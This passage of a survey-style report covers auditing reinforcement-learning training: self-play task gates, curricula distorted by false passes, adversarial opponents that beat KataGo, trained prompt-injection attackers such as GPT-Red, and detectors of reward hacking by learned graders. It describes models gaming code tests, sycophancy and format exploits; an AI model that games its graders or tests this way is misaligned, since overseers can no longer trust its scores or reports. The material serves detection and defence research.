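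The two most surprising failures occurred when the solver's reward used the real output. Without the gate, the proposer filled the pool with programs whose output depended on random ordering, how the computer displayed decimal numbers, or side effects. The recorded output was only one of several possible, so a solver that understood the program perfectly could still receive no reward.

The small language is an exception because programs written in it can't be ambiguous. When the solver's reward used the real result, accuracy stayed near its starting level even without the gate, because the interpreter already did what the gate does. When the reward came from agreement, accuracy fell in this language too, so ambiguous programs can't be the only cause of collapse.

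Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate was enough for stability with every reward they tested. The coding difference is far too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the conclusion is based on one small model, with no reported repeat runs. The paper's labels also make the evidence from the small language look stronger than it is. The paper describes an accuracy of 0.60 as learning and 0.58 as staying at the baseline, but the two differ by only three answers on a test of 150 problems.

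The gate in this experiment establishes that a task has one stable answer, but not that its grader is hard to cheat. Predicting a program's output leaves much less room for cheating than repairing a software project does. For software repair tasks, a gate that only runs the program twice would miss most of the exploits in the previous sections.

Without the gate, when the solver's reward came from agreement among its attempts, coding accuracy collapsed sooner if the proposer's solve rate was based on the real output rather than the claimed one. Pu and colleagues call this the grounded proposer paradox. They argue that a proposer scored on real output writes clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts can most easily agree on the same wrong answer.

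The final results in the small language don't add support for the paradox. The run whose proposer used real results ended at 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the run that used claimed results. This doesn't contradict the paradox, which concerns the speed of collapse, but with single runs it is too early to treat the paradox as a general rule. With the gate on, the same pairing of proposer and solver rewards reached 0.67.

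### Agreement minus accuracy

An agreement reward can stay high while the answers get worse, so Pu and colleagues track the difference between the reward and the true accuracy. An answer's reward is the share of attempts in its group, including itself, that gave the same answer. For example, in a group of 16 attempts, 14 might give the same wrong answer, one the correct answer, and one a different wrong answer. The calculation is then as follows.

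1. Each of the 14 matching answers earns 14/16 = 0.875.
2. Each of the other two earns 1/16 = 0.0625.
3. The mean reward is (14 × 0.875 + 2 × 0.0625) / 16 = 0.77.
4. The accuracy is 1/16 = 0.06.
5. The gap is 0.77 − 0.06 = 0.71.

Training on this group would make the problem worse. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The common wrong answer gets a score of about +0.4 and the correct one about −2.6, so the update strongly discourages the only correct attempt. Once all 16 attempts agree on the wrong output, every reward is 1, the gap is 1, and nothing in the solver's rewards favours any other answer. In both coding runs with an agreement reward and no gate, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps.

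An auditor needs the real outputs to calculate the gap, so a developer who uses an agreement reward because no answer key exists must label a sample by other means. It is better to look at the gap for each task before averaging. If 8 of 16 attempts are correct and the other 8 all differ, the mean reward is 0.28 and the accuracy is 0.5, so the gap is −0.22. In an average, enough negative gaps like this one can cancel the positive gaps from tasks on which the solver has settled on a wrong answer.

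### A gate that leaks

Real gates make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tested a gate that admitted a fixed share of the programs that failed its check. They tried seven leak rates, from 0 (no failing programs admitted) to 1 (all admitted), on the coding task with an agreement reward and a proposer that relied on its own claimed outputs.

The measurements taken during training changed first. At a leak rate of 0.05, the gap on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on separate output-prediction problems barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. That accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 0.20, but only 0.004 at a leak rate of 0.40. A broader average that included other kinds of problems was 0.329 at a leak rate of 0.40, slightly above its value before training, and fell below its pre-training value only at a leak rate of 0.70.

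An auditor who watched only the broad average would have missed that a run had lost almost all its ability at the task it trained on. The gap gave a much earlier warning, but it was 0.16 even with no leak. An alarm should therefore go off when the gap rises above the level seen with a strict gate, not whenever it is above zero.

The leak rate can also stay the same while the pool gets worse. Suppose a gate admits 40% of bad tasks and all good ones. If 20% of the proposer's tasks are bad, they make up 0.08 / 0.88, or 9%, of the admitted tasks. If the proposer's share of bad tasks rises to 80%, they make up 0.32 / 0.52, or 62%. Results for a fixed set of tasks don't account for this shift. Pu and colleagues cite a proof by Rad and colleagues that training on fixed tasks with a noisy verifier remains useful as long as the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. By that measure,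 the gate Pu and colleagues used was still informative at a leak rate of 0.40, but the model had collapsed.

A single test of the gate that admits tasks is not enough. At each checkpoint, the auditor can take a random sample of newly admitted tasks and have people or stricter software check whether each has one correct answer. If none of 300 sampled tasks is bad, the true share of bad tasks among new admissions is probably below 1%. Checking a smaller sample of rejected tasks would show whether the gate is also discarding good ones.

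Late in the strictest run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool. This will tempt developers to loosen a strict gate, but relaxing it to a leak rate of 0.20 didn't increase the share. When the researchers trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then allowed a leak of 0.05, accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the gate stayed strict. This is hard to reconcile with the run that leaked at the same rate from the start and lost almost nothing. Either a late leak does more harm or single runs vary a lot, and only repeated runs could show which. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks when the proposer runs out of new ones.

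### How false passes distort a curriculum

Even when every task is valid, a grader that accepts wrong answers can mislead the rule that sets the difficulty. Choubey and colleagues adjust the difficulty level d of each environment after every training step:

new d = d + 2 × (accuracy − 0.5)

The result is kept between 0 and the environment's highest level. The rule's target accuracy is 0.5, because the model learns most from a group of attempts when some succeed and others fail. In the experiment, 86% of groups contained both successes and failures, compared with 55% in a training stage on fixed data.

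Suppose the grader passes 90% of attempts, but 40% of attempts do the task and 50% pass by using an exploit. The rule raises the difficulty by 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8 of a level. Using the true success rate of 40%, it would have lowered the difficulty by 0.2 of a level, since 2 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.2. The solver now faces harder tasks when it needed slightly easier ones, so honest attempts earn less reward and the incentive to use the exploit grows.

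The error can keep growing. If an exploit works at every level and the policy uses it in 60% of attempts, measured accuracy can't fall below 0.6, and the difficulty keeps rising to the maximum. The system in this example temporarily retires an environment after five steps at the top level, so in the schedule a hacked environment would look like one that the solver had mastered.

False rejects have the opposite effect. If the solver succeeds in 70% of attempts and the grader rejects half of those correct solutions, measured accuracy is 35%. The difficulty then falls by 0.3 when it should rise by 0.4, so the solver keeps practising what it can already do.

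An auditor can detect both errors by regrading a sample of attempts from each environment with a stricter method and recalculating the updates. If difficulty rises steadily while corrected accuracy is below 0.5, that is a clear sign that false passes are causing the increase.

### Quarantining an environment

Choubey and colleagues also have a rule for environments in which AI judges supply part of the reward. The system compares the judges' reward with a held-out score from human experts or from a judge that training never uses. If the reward rises over a set number of steps while the held-out score stays flat or falls, the system removes the environment from training until a person has reviewed it.

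The rule was part of their training system, but they didn't test how well it works. They report that no quarantine was left unresolved at the end, which could mean the rule caught several hacks and reviewers dealt with them, or that it was never triggered. They don't report how many environments it stopped, how many hacks it missed or what happened without it. One figure shows an environment in quarantine, but it also includes a family of tasks that the experiment excluded from training, so it is probably an illustration rather than a record of the experiment.

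The rule as written would also miss many hacks. When true quality is flat, random variation makes the held-out score appear to rise about half the time, and then the rule doesn't fire. The rule can also stop a healthy environment where quality is improving slowly and the held-out score is noisy. A more reliable rule would require the reward to rise clearly faster than the held-out score, allowing for noise in both. The held-out judge can drift or share the training judges' weaknesses, so people should score some of the sample.

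A developer can test the rule by planting a known exploit in a few environments during a test run. The number of training steps before the system quarantines each one shows how much hacked training the rule would let through, and the number of untouched environments it quarantines shows how much review work the rule would create.

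## Testing game-playing agents with opponents trained to beat them

In self-play for games such as Go, chess or poker, the reward is reliable, but the agent plays only copies of itself, and its win rate against them is a poor measure of strength. An agent wins as often as it loses against its current copy, however badly it plays. It can also beat older copies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that switches from always playing rock to always playing paper beats its previous version every time. It does so again when it switches to scissors and then back to rock, but it never becomes harder to beat.

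An auditor can look for an agent's weaknesses directly by training a new opponent specifically to beat it. This resembles the attacks on graders, except that the target is the agent.

### What the best opponent would gain

Game theorists call the quantity to measure exploitability. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, it is the amount a player loses to the best possible opponent, compared with perfect play:

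exploitability(π) = v* − min over π′ of v(π, π′)

Here v(π, π′) is the average payoff of policy π against opponent π′, and v* is the payoff when both sides play perfectly. The best response to π is the opponent that minimizes v(π, π′). If the two sides of the game differ, as in Go, the auditor averages over both.

Take a rock-paper-scissors player who plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. A win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so v* is 0. The opponent's options have these average payoffs:

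- Rock: 0.25 − 0.25 = 0
- Paper: 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25
- Scissors: 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25

The best response is to play paper every time, so the player's exploitability is 0.25 per game. Against a copy of itself, the player would average 0. A player who always chooses rock would also average 0 against a copy of itself, even though its exploitability is 1.

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that exploitability can't distinguish a strong chess agent that loses to one clever line of play from an agent that always resigns. Both are as exploitable as possible, so the paper suggests also looking at how much training an attacker needs.

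### Why large games allow only a lower bound

Finding the exact best response means working through the whole game, which is impossible in Go because it has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ decision points. But if the auditor freezes the agent, its moves become part of the environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning can train an attacker. The best response gains at least as much as any attacker, so the attacker's gain is a lower bound on exploitability. For example, an attacker that wins 97% of its Go games, playing both colours equally often, gains 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 per game, so the agent's exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a maximum of 1.

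The bound can be loose. In two small games where Timbers and colleagues could calculate the maximum possible gain exactly, their attackers achieved between 86% and almost 100% of it. In a much larger poker game, their attacker achieved only 69% of the possible gain against an opponent that always called.

### The attacks on KataGo

The best-known attacks are on KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo. Each attacker started with a random network and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game to the full program, so it first faced early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

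The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, which means choosing moves without looking ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar scoring trick against their own copy of AlphaZero, and note that human players would have counted those games as wins for AlphaZero. An auditor should therefore look at the games before deciding whether an attack has found bad play or an oddity in the scoring.

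Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained another. The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is more than enough to beat the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games against the original KataGo searching ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the new attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

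The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet human amateurs beat the attacker. Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern because an attacker that beat everyone could just be a stronger player, which wouldn't reveal a specific weakness in KataGo. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring of stones. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

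### Three defences, each beaten by a new attacker

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of self-play games from positions with such rings. The old attacker then won almost no games, but after further training against the new networks, it won 47% of games at a search of 4,096 positions per move, using a variation of the same trick.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and also tested two other defences. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design had caused the blind spot. They then trained new attackers against each defended agent.

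| Defended agent | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows for the same agent involve different attackers. All but the first exploited rings of stones. The first got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and its success rate fell when KataGo searched more. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports a similar decline for the attacker in the second row, from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. The defences made attacks harder but didn't remove the weakness.

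The agent with nine rounds of defence shows most clearly why an auditor needs a new attacker. It lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against, as long as it searched a little. But a new attacker, made with less than 5% of the computing power that went into the agent, beat it in 81% of games. The defence did help, since that attacker's win rate fell to 4% when the agent searched 4,096 positions. The vision transformer's failure rules out the old network design as the cause, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause.

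These results are dated for KataGo, because the newest network they cover is from May 2024. A brief search found no published attack on a later one. But the underlying problem also appears in recent work on other games. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, compared ByteRL, the champion program for a digital card game, with an agent that searches ahead. The two looked equally strong in head-to-head games, of which the search agent won 50.5%. A trained attacker, however, won 90.1% of its games against ByteRL and 61.9% against the search agent. The comparison isn't exact, because the search agent knew its opponent's deck in the attack runs but not in the head-to-head games. Still, the head-to-head games didn't reveal this 28-point difference, which is too large to dismiss easily.

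### Exploiters inside the training run

DeepMind built the same check into the training of AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019. Alongside the main agents, DeepMind trained exploiter agents, which didn't have to be good all-round players. Some played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses, while others looked for strategies that the whole pool of past and present agents handled badly. DeepMind added frozen copies of the exploiters to the pool so that the main agents had to learn to beat them, and regularly reset exploiters to an earlier state so that they would start their search again.

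Wang and colleagues suggest that training with a varied pool like this may produce agents that are harder to exploit than those from ordinary self-play, though it takes more computation. An auditor still can't treat these exploiters as an independent test, because the main agents train against them. At least one attacker should stay out of training, for the same reason that a held-out score should stay out of the reward.

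Competing agents can also find faults in the game itself. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The reward matched the aim of the game, but the simulated physics had flaws. Seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the hiders' walls, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. Some hiders learned to force ramps out of the play area, where seekers couldn't use them. Self-play rewards exploiting a flaw in the simulator just as it rewards a clever strategy, so someone has to watch the games, especially after one side suddenly starts winning.

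This risk grows when language models write the games. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 26 new games for self-play and had a second model write each game again from the same description. They ran both versions with the same random seeds and sequence of choices, and rejected the game if any outcome differed. This test can catch code that doesn't match the rules, but it can't catch flaws in the rules themselves or flaws that appear only after moves it never makes, which a trained attacker might find.

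### Language models as opponents

Researchers who train language models through competitive games often test them against a fixed set of opponents. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025), for example, used four test opponents, including two older OpenAI models and a search program. Such opponents show whether a model has become better at the game, but they don't adapt to its weaknesses. *SPIRAL* (2025), which trains language models through self-play, found that a model trained against a fixed opponent learned to exploit that opponent's unchanging strategy. This is usually unwanted in training, but in an audit the attacker should exploit the tested agent in the same way.

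Sometimes a simple calculation is enough to find the best response. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six language models play a one-shot game in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. The second player earns 2 units for a mismatch and 1 for a match. With perfect play, the first player chooses Top half the time, and the second averages 1.5 units. When the first player's prize for matching on Top was highest, models that reasoned before answering chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. At 95%, an opponent who always makes the choice that mismatches Top averages 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.95 units, 30% more than against a perfect player.

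An average can hide this kind of predictability. In a version with equal prizes, all 1,440 of the replies from Google's Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Foster had varied the order, so Gemma chose each action exactly half the time, as perfect play requires, but an opponent who knew the order could have predicted every choice.

OpenAI uses trained attackers on a much larger scale to test whether models obey malicious instructions hidden in web pages, files and messages. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model alongside a varied group of defenders. The attacker earned reward for a successful attack, and the defenders for resisting it and finishing their original task. The attacker's reward needed auditing too, because an attacker can earn it by changing things that a real adversary couldn't reach. Automated checks gave these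 invalid attacks a reward of 0. A defender can also exploit its reward, by refusing everything. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a similar game that includes harmless requests to prevent this.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks that GPT-Red generated, so this resembles testing the defended KataGo with an attacker it had already trained against. The scenarios were new, which makes the test harder than a replay of old attacks, but a stricter test would train a new attacker against the frozen GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues report, without giving figures, that attackers trained against a defender that didn't improve did better against that model and worse against others. Such attackers are therefore well suited to auditing one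 particular model, though they make a poor general tool.

### What a failed attack leaves open

Even if an attacker loses hundreds of games in a row, a better attacker could still win every game. Timbers and colleagues' attack failed on a chess agent that was certainly beatable, since it couldn't beat the standard chess program Stockfish above a fairly low setting. They believe their attacker never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. One remedy is to increase the difficulty gradually, as Wang and colleagues did.

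The attacker's settings also matter. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested 432 versions of an attack on six defended agents and found that the settings that worked best on one agent often failed on others. These attacks distorted what the agents observed instead of playing against them, but the same problem probably affects trained opponents. This sensitivity to settings also makes trends harder to interpret. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), attackers gained less and less from a Liar's Poker agent as its self-play training went on. The agent may have become harder to exploit, or its remaining weaknesses may have become too hard for that type of attacker to find. Before treating a failed attack as evidence of robustness, an auditor should check that the same method succeeds on an agent with a known weakness, such as an old KataGo network.

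In games that aren't zero-sum, a successful attack may reveal nothing about the agent's weaknesses. If two players have to cooperate to earn reward, an attacker can drive the agent's score to zero by refusing to take part. The simplest attack in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) did this to every agent that faced it. The researchers got useful results only by requiring the attacker to behave in a way that would make sense for a player pursuing its own reward.

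A result for one version of the agent also may not hold for another. When Wang and colleagues tested their attacker on different versions of KataGo, attacks that worked on the latest network also worked on a somewhat older one but not on a very early one, and early attacks failed on later networks. An auditor therefore has to train attackers again for each version that matters. Continuing from the previous attacker takes less compute and tests whether the old weakness is gone. Tseng and colleagues also started some attackers from a much earlier stage to encourage new strategies, and one of these attackers found the trick with the two stones.

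## Auditing reward models and rubric graders

Developers use learned graders for tasks such as medical explanations and short stories, which can't be scored by fixed rules, as a game of Go can, or tested by running them, as code can. The grader is either a reward model or an AI judge with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If the weights add up to 10, an answer that meets criteria worth 5 and 2 earns 0.7.

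An auditor can't prove a reward model or rubric grader wrong by comparing an answer with a reference solution, because good answers differ. Evidence has to come from how small changes affect scores, from the grader's internals, or from how answers drift during training.

### What learned graders reward by mistake

A reward model learns whatever set the preferred answers apart in its training data. If people preferred detailed answers, and these were usually longer, the model may reward length even when the extra words add nothing. Graders can also come to favour bullet points, flattery or stock phrases this way. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) describes an AI judge that gave 8.2 out of 10 to a repetitive answer full of bullet points and headings, and 8.1 to a clear, concise summary. People gave them 5.1 and 7.9 respectively.

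A habit can spread beyond the setting in which the grader rewarded it. The reward that favoured goblins was for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training carried the habit into other modes. *Where the goblins came from* reports that OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time the company found the cause.

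Rubrics make the standard explicit, but a judge can still misapply them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science tasks and had a panel of stronger models from other families check the results. With weak judges, the reward rose without a matching rise in the panel's scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on grader errors, gives a weak judge's false-accept rates as 10.3% on medical rubrics and 19.8% on science rubrics, and its false-reject rates as 6.8% and 4.4%. Under a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training.

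A strong judge showed no such trend, but the rubric was still flawed. When other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Because a better judge applies a poor rubric more faithfully, an auditor should include some comparisons without the rubric.

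### The over-optimisation curve

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton described what became the standard picture of reward-model over-optimisation. The proxy reward and the true quality of the answers rise together at first, but quality then peaks and falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. A developer who could measure both would stop training when quality peaked.

Later experiments show that the shape of the curve depends on the kind of hacking. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tracked both measures for three kinds in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Only length bias followed the classic curve, with an early peak. For sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), the two measures stayed together for a long time before separating. In coding, soon after the model discovered how to exploit the tests,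 performance collapsed to below where it had been before reinforcement learning. Checking every few hundred steps might therefore be enough for sycophancy but far too infrequent for coding.

### Changing the form and keeping the content

A stress test checks whether a high score survives a change that shouldn't matter. For each answer, Akter and colleagues follow these steps:

1. The judge scores the original answer.
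2. A program makes five versions with different formatting, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. The length stays within 5% of the original.
3. The program makes five more versions that keep the formatting but paraphrase or condense the text.
4. Automated checks discard versions whose meaning has changed too much.
5. Subtracting the average score of each group from the original score gives the format sensitivity, Δ_format, and the content sensitivity, Δ_content.

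The test statistic is the share of the total that comes from format:

G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content)

Suppose the original answer scores 0.80, its reformatted versions average 0.50 and its reworded versions average 0.70. Then G = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75, which is above the paper's threshold of 0.6, so the test flags the answer. This calculation leaves out the tiny constant that the full formula adds to avoid division by zero.

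Akter and colleagues tested this on 1,200 examples that three people had labelled. The examples came from four tasks, including summarisation and safety refusals, and the judge was GPT-4 or a Llama model. The full method combines the stress test with two other detectors. One tracks whether the judge's scores still correlate with human scores, and the other looks for right answers with invalid reasoning. The table gives F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are real hacks) and recall (the share of real hacks that the method flags).

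| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.534 |
| Formatting features | 0.565 |
| Disagreement among several reward models | 0.687 |
| Full method without the stress test | 0.694 |
| Judge hardened against gaming | 0.700 |
| Full method | 0.734 |
| Full method with the hardened judge | 0.789 |

The stress test therefore adds 4 points to the result from the other two detectors. The paper's headline figures of 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall are too favourable, because they match the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. Its ablation, which removes one component at a time, gives 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall for the full method, consistent with the F1 of 0.734.

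The paper also reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 episodes from games, simulated robots and similar environments. But the same researchers had already published both figures, for the same number of episodes, in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025). That paper attributes the figures to six detectors, none of which is a stress test. The newer paper's results for language models are the ones to rely on.

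Stress tests miss most exploits that don't depend on form. On its own, the test caught 76.4% of format-dependent hacks, but only 14.2% of confident hallucinations, 11.7% of sycophantic answers and 18.3% of fabricated citations. Tracking the correlation with human scores caught 67% to 71% of these last three types. In one experiment with GPT-4 as the judge, that correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, and the detector flagged the drop at the fourth. Across the experiments, the detector gave its warning a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality.

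The formula for G also allows values above 1, although the paper says that G lies between 0 and 1. In the paper's own example of an exploit, Δ_format is 0.31 and Δ_content is −0.12, which makes G about 1.6. G can also be high when both differences are very small. If Δ_format is 0.02 and Δ_content is 0.01, G is 0.67 and the test flags an answer whose formatting hardly mattered. Requiring a minimum Δ_format would prevent this.

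A third problem is that the reworded versions are supposed to keep the original meaning, so a good judge should give them nearly the same score. An auditor would learn more by damaging the content, such as by deleting a key fact, and checking whether the score falls. Rajan's corrupted scientific outputs exposed faulty graders in the same way.

### Training a hacker and an auditor together

Stress tests check for exploits that someone has thought of in advance. Adversarial Reward Auditing, a method by Beigi and colleagues, instead trains a model to find exploits. It keeps the reward model frozen and trains two other models, a hacker and an auditor, against each other. The auditor is a small neural network that estimates the probability that a response is genuine. Its input is the reward model's activations, the internal numbers computed just before the score. The hacker is a language model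 whose reward is higher when the reward model scores its response highly and lower when the auditor rates the response as unlikely to be genuine.

The auditor learns from examples of genuine and exploitative responses. The genuine ones are those people preferred in the original preference data. Exploits are harder to choose because some of the hacker's high-scoring responses may simply be good. Beigi and colleagues use two quantities to select the exploits. In the notation used here, w is the preferred response to a prompt, l is the rejected one, y is the hacker's response, R is the reward and h is the activations.

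The first quantity is the excess proxy reward:

G = max(0, (R(y) − R(w)) / |R(w) − R(l)|)

Here, G is the amount by which the hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. It is unrelated to the G in the stress test. If the rejected response gets a reward of 0.4, the preferred one 0.6 and the hacker's 0.9, then G = (0.9 − 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4) = 1.5.

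The second quantity, C, is the alignment with the local preference direction:

C = cosine of the angle between h(y) − h(l) and h(w) − h(l)

The difference h(w) − h(l) is the change in activations from a worse answer to a better one. C is 1 if the hacker's response differs from the rejected one in exactly that direction, and 0 if the two directions are unrelated.

The product (1 − C) × G is high when a response scores better than the preferred answer for a reason other than the one that made the preferred answer better. In the example, where G is 1.5, the product is 1.2 when C is 0.2 and 0.15 when C is 0.9. Responses with a high product become the auditor's examples of exploits. After a warm-up, the auditor updates only when the hacker is getting past it, and it also trains on earlier exploits that it missed.

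The finished auditor then gates the reward during ordinary training. The system multiplies the proxy reward by Aᵞ, where A is the auditor's probability that the response is genuine and γ sets how severe the penalty is. With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward and one with A = 0.2 keeps 4%.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The drift penalty, a common defence against over-optimisation, lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. The retrained reward model learned from the hacker's responses but was used without an auditor.

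| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | With drift penalty | With retrained reward model | With auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Length of summaries (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 261 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming of code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Coding problems solved on held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

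Much of the improvement comes from retraining the reward model on the hacker's responses, and the rest comes from the auditor. With the auditor, the model also keeps nearly all the helpfulness that it loses under the drift penalty. The pattern is the same for the other two models.

The auditor's ability to recognise exploits is harder to judge. On 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all with high proxy rewards, the reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploitative ones. The auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21, and GPT-4's, based on reading the text, were 0.78 and 0.34. However, the genuine responses came from the preference dataset, so if the exploits came from trained models, the auditor may partly have learned to distinguish the two sources.

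The paper's accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports error rates of 4.4% to 8.6%, and a classifier that makes so few errors of both kinds must rank a random genuine response above a random exploit at least 85% of the time. Elsewhere the paper reports an average of 82% for this probability. The two results probably come from different test sets, with the error rates measured on the easier one.

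An auditor trained on one type of hacking may fail on another. Training on sycophancy helped with length bias and vice versa, but for transfer to or from coding, the ranking probability was only 55% to 62%, where 50% is chance. The method also can't detect errors in the preference data. If people had consistently preferred flattery, a flattering response would lie along the preference direction and look genuine. The auditor also needs access to activations, so an outsider who can see only the scores can't use it.

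The auditor stays frozen during ordinary training. Beigi and colleagues argue that it can withstand this because it has already faced stronger pressure from a hacker trained to evade it. KataGo's defences failed against new attackers after similar training, so it would be wise to train a new hacker against the finished auditor before relying on it.

### Finding when the hacking began

An auditor who has only the training logs can look for the point when hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built runs in which they knew roughly where that point was. One judge gave each answer a clean score using its rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a friendly closing phrase, self-praise and a fixed three-part format.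 The policy was a four-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions or on following instructions.

Hacking occurred in six of the eight runs. The researchers tracked the average gap between the rewarded score and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which both measures were above set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, used the most common onset as the reference, and reported the full range.

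The onset ranged from step 68 to step 478, and came sooner for features that often appeared in good answers anyway. Self-praise, which was more common in poor answers early in training, took more than 450 steps on both tasks. This suggests that an auditor should look first for features that accompany good answers, because ordinary training already reinforces them.

Wang and colleagues then gave a language-model agent the prompts, answers, rewarded scores and rubrics from every step, but not the clean scores or the bonuses. The agent could read samples and run its own analyses. In successful searches it followed a pattern that the paper calls bracket-and-shrink:

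1. It samples answers from the beginning, middle and end of training.
2. It picks a habit that has become more common and could be earning reward.
3. It measures how common the habit is at widely spaced steps, to find one step before the rise and one after it.
4. It checks more steps between these two until it has a narrow range.
5. It reports an onset, with evidence from before, during and after the rise.

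The paper describes three successes in detail. In a medical run, the agent noticed that more and more answers ended with a phrase starting "feel free", and it dated the onset to step 91, which matched the reference. In an instruction-following run, it found that "empower" and related words were spreading among high-scoring answers, and it chose step 115 when the reference was 116. In the third run, the habit was self-praise, which word counts don't capture well, so the agent had to read and compare high-scoring answers. It chose step 480 when the reference was 478.

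In a fourth case, an agent confidently misidentified when the hacking began. It compared the first checkpoint with the last, without checking any in between, and saw correctly that the model was hacking by the end. It then gave the final step, 631, where the hacking was most obvious, as the onset. The reference onset was step 116. This was an exploratory run with a different underlying model, so it doesn't count towards the results below, but a person in a hurry could easily make the same mistake.

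The table compares the best version of the agent with Claude Code (a general coding agent) running Claude Opus, and with a simple monitor that reads three answers and their reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Run | Reference onset (interval) | Search agent | Claude Code with Opus | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| Instructions, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
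| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Medical, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | no alarm |
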